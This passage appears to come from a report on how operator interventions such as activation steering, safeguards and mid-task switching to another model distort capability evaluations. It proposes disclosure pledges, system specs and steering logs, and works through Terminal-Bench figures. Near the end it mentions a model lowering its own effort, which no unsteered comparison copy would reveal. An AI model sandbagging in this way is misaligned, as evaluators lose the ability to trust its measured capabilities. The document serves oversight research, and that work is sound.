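For now, an operator's own account is a better source than the model's. If a developer discloses that it limits the model on certain kinds of request, evaluators know not to treat poor results on those requests as a measure of ability. Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that apply only under certain conditions, and that employees treat a breach as grounds for whistleblowing. It also suggests that companies publish a "system spec" covering everything that shapes the model's output, including changes made while it runs. Any disclosure would need to be prominent. Anthropic disclosed the Fable safeguards, but customers who read only the launch announcement would not have seen the disclosure.

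Users need a log to see which of their own results an intervention affected, because a general disclosure doesn't include that information. The news article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes such a log from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks. Fable refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Because the log recorded each switch as a separate event, the evaluators could report results separately for tasks that Fable had done alone and tasks where Opus had contributed.

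A useful steering log would record the vector, the layer, the strength and the turns on which steering was active. This would show that an intervention took place, but not how much it changed the result. The unsteered tasks are not a fair comparison for the steered ones, because the classifier selects tasks by subject and the selected subjects may be harder or easier than the rest.

Running the same tasks without the intervention gives a better estimate. Anthropic could do this for Fable's visible safeguards because it also had Mythos 5, the same model without them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of Fable's runs switching to Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% by itself. If the switched runs had been typical ones and Opus had done them from the start, Fable's expected score would have been

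0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%

The switches would then explain 1.1 points of the 3.7-point gap. The rest could be chance, or Opus may do especially badly on the flagged tasks, or changing models partway through a task may itself hurt performance. Comparing the two models task by task, using the log, would help separate these explanations. Without the log and the comparison model, an outside evaluator would have only the 84.3%.

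An evaluator would also need many tasks. If a model solves 50% of tasks without steering and 40% with it, an evaluator would need to run nearly 400 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level. The operator also decides which versions the evaluator receives, so the evaluator can trust the comparison only to the extent that there is evidence that one version really is unsteered. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that outside evaluators currently lack the time and model access needed for rigorous testing.

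An unsteered copy of the model would give evaluators the fair comparison that the blue team lacked in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, but it helps only if the operator's steering caused the drop in performance. If the model lowers its own effort, the unsteered copy will do the same, and the two will get similar scores.
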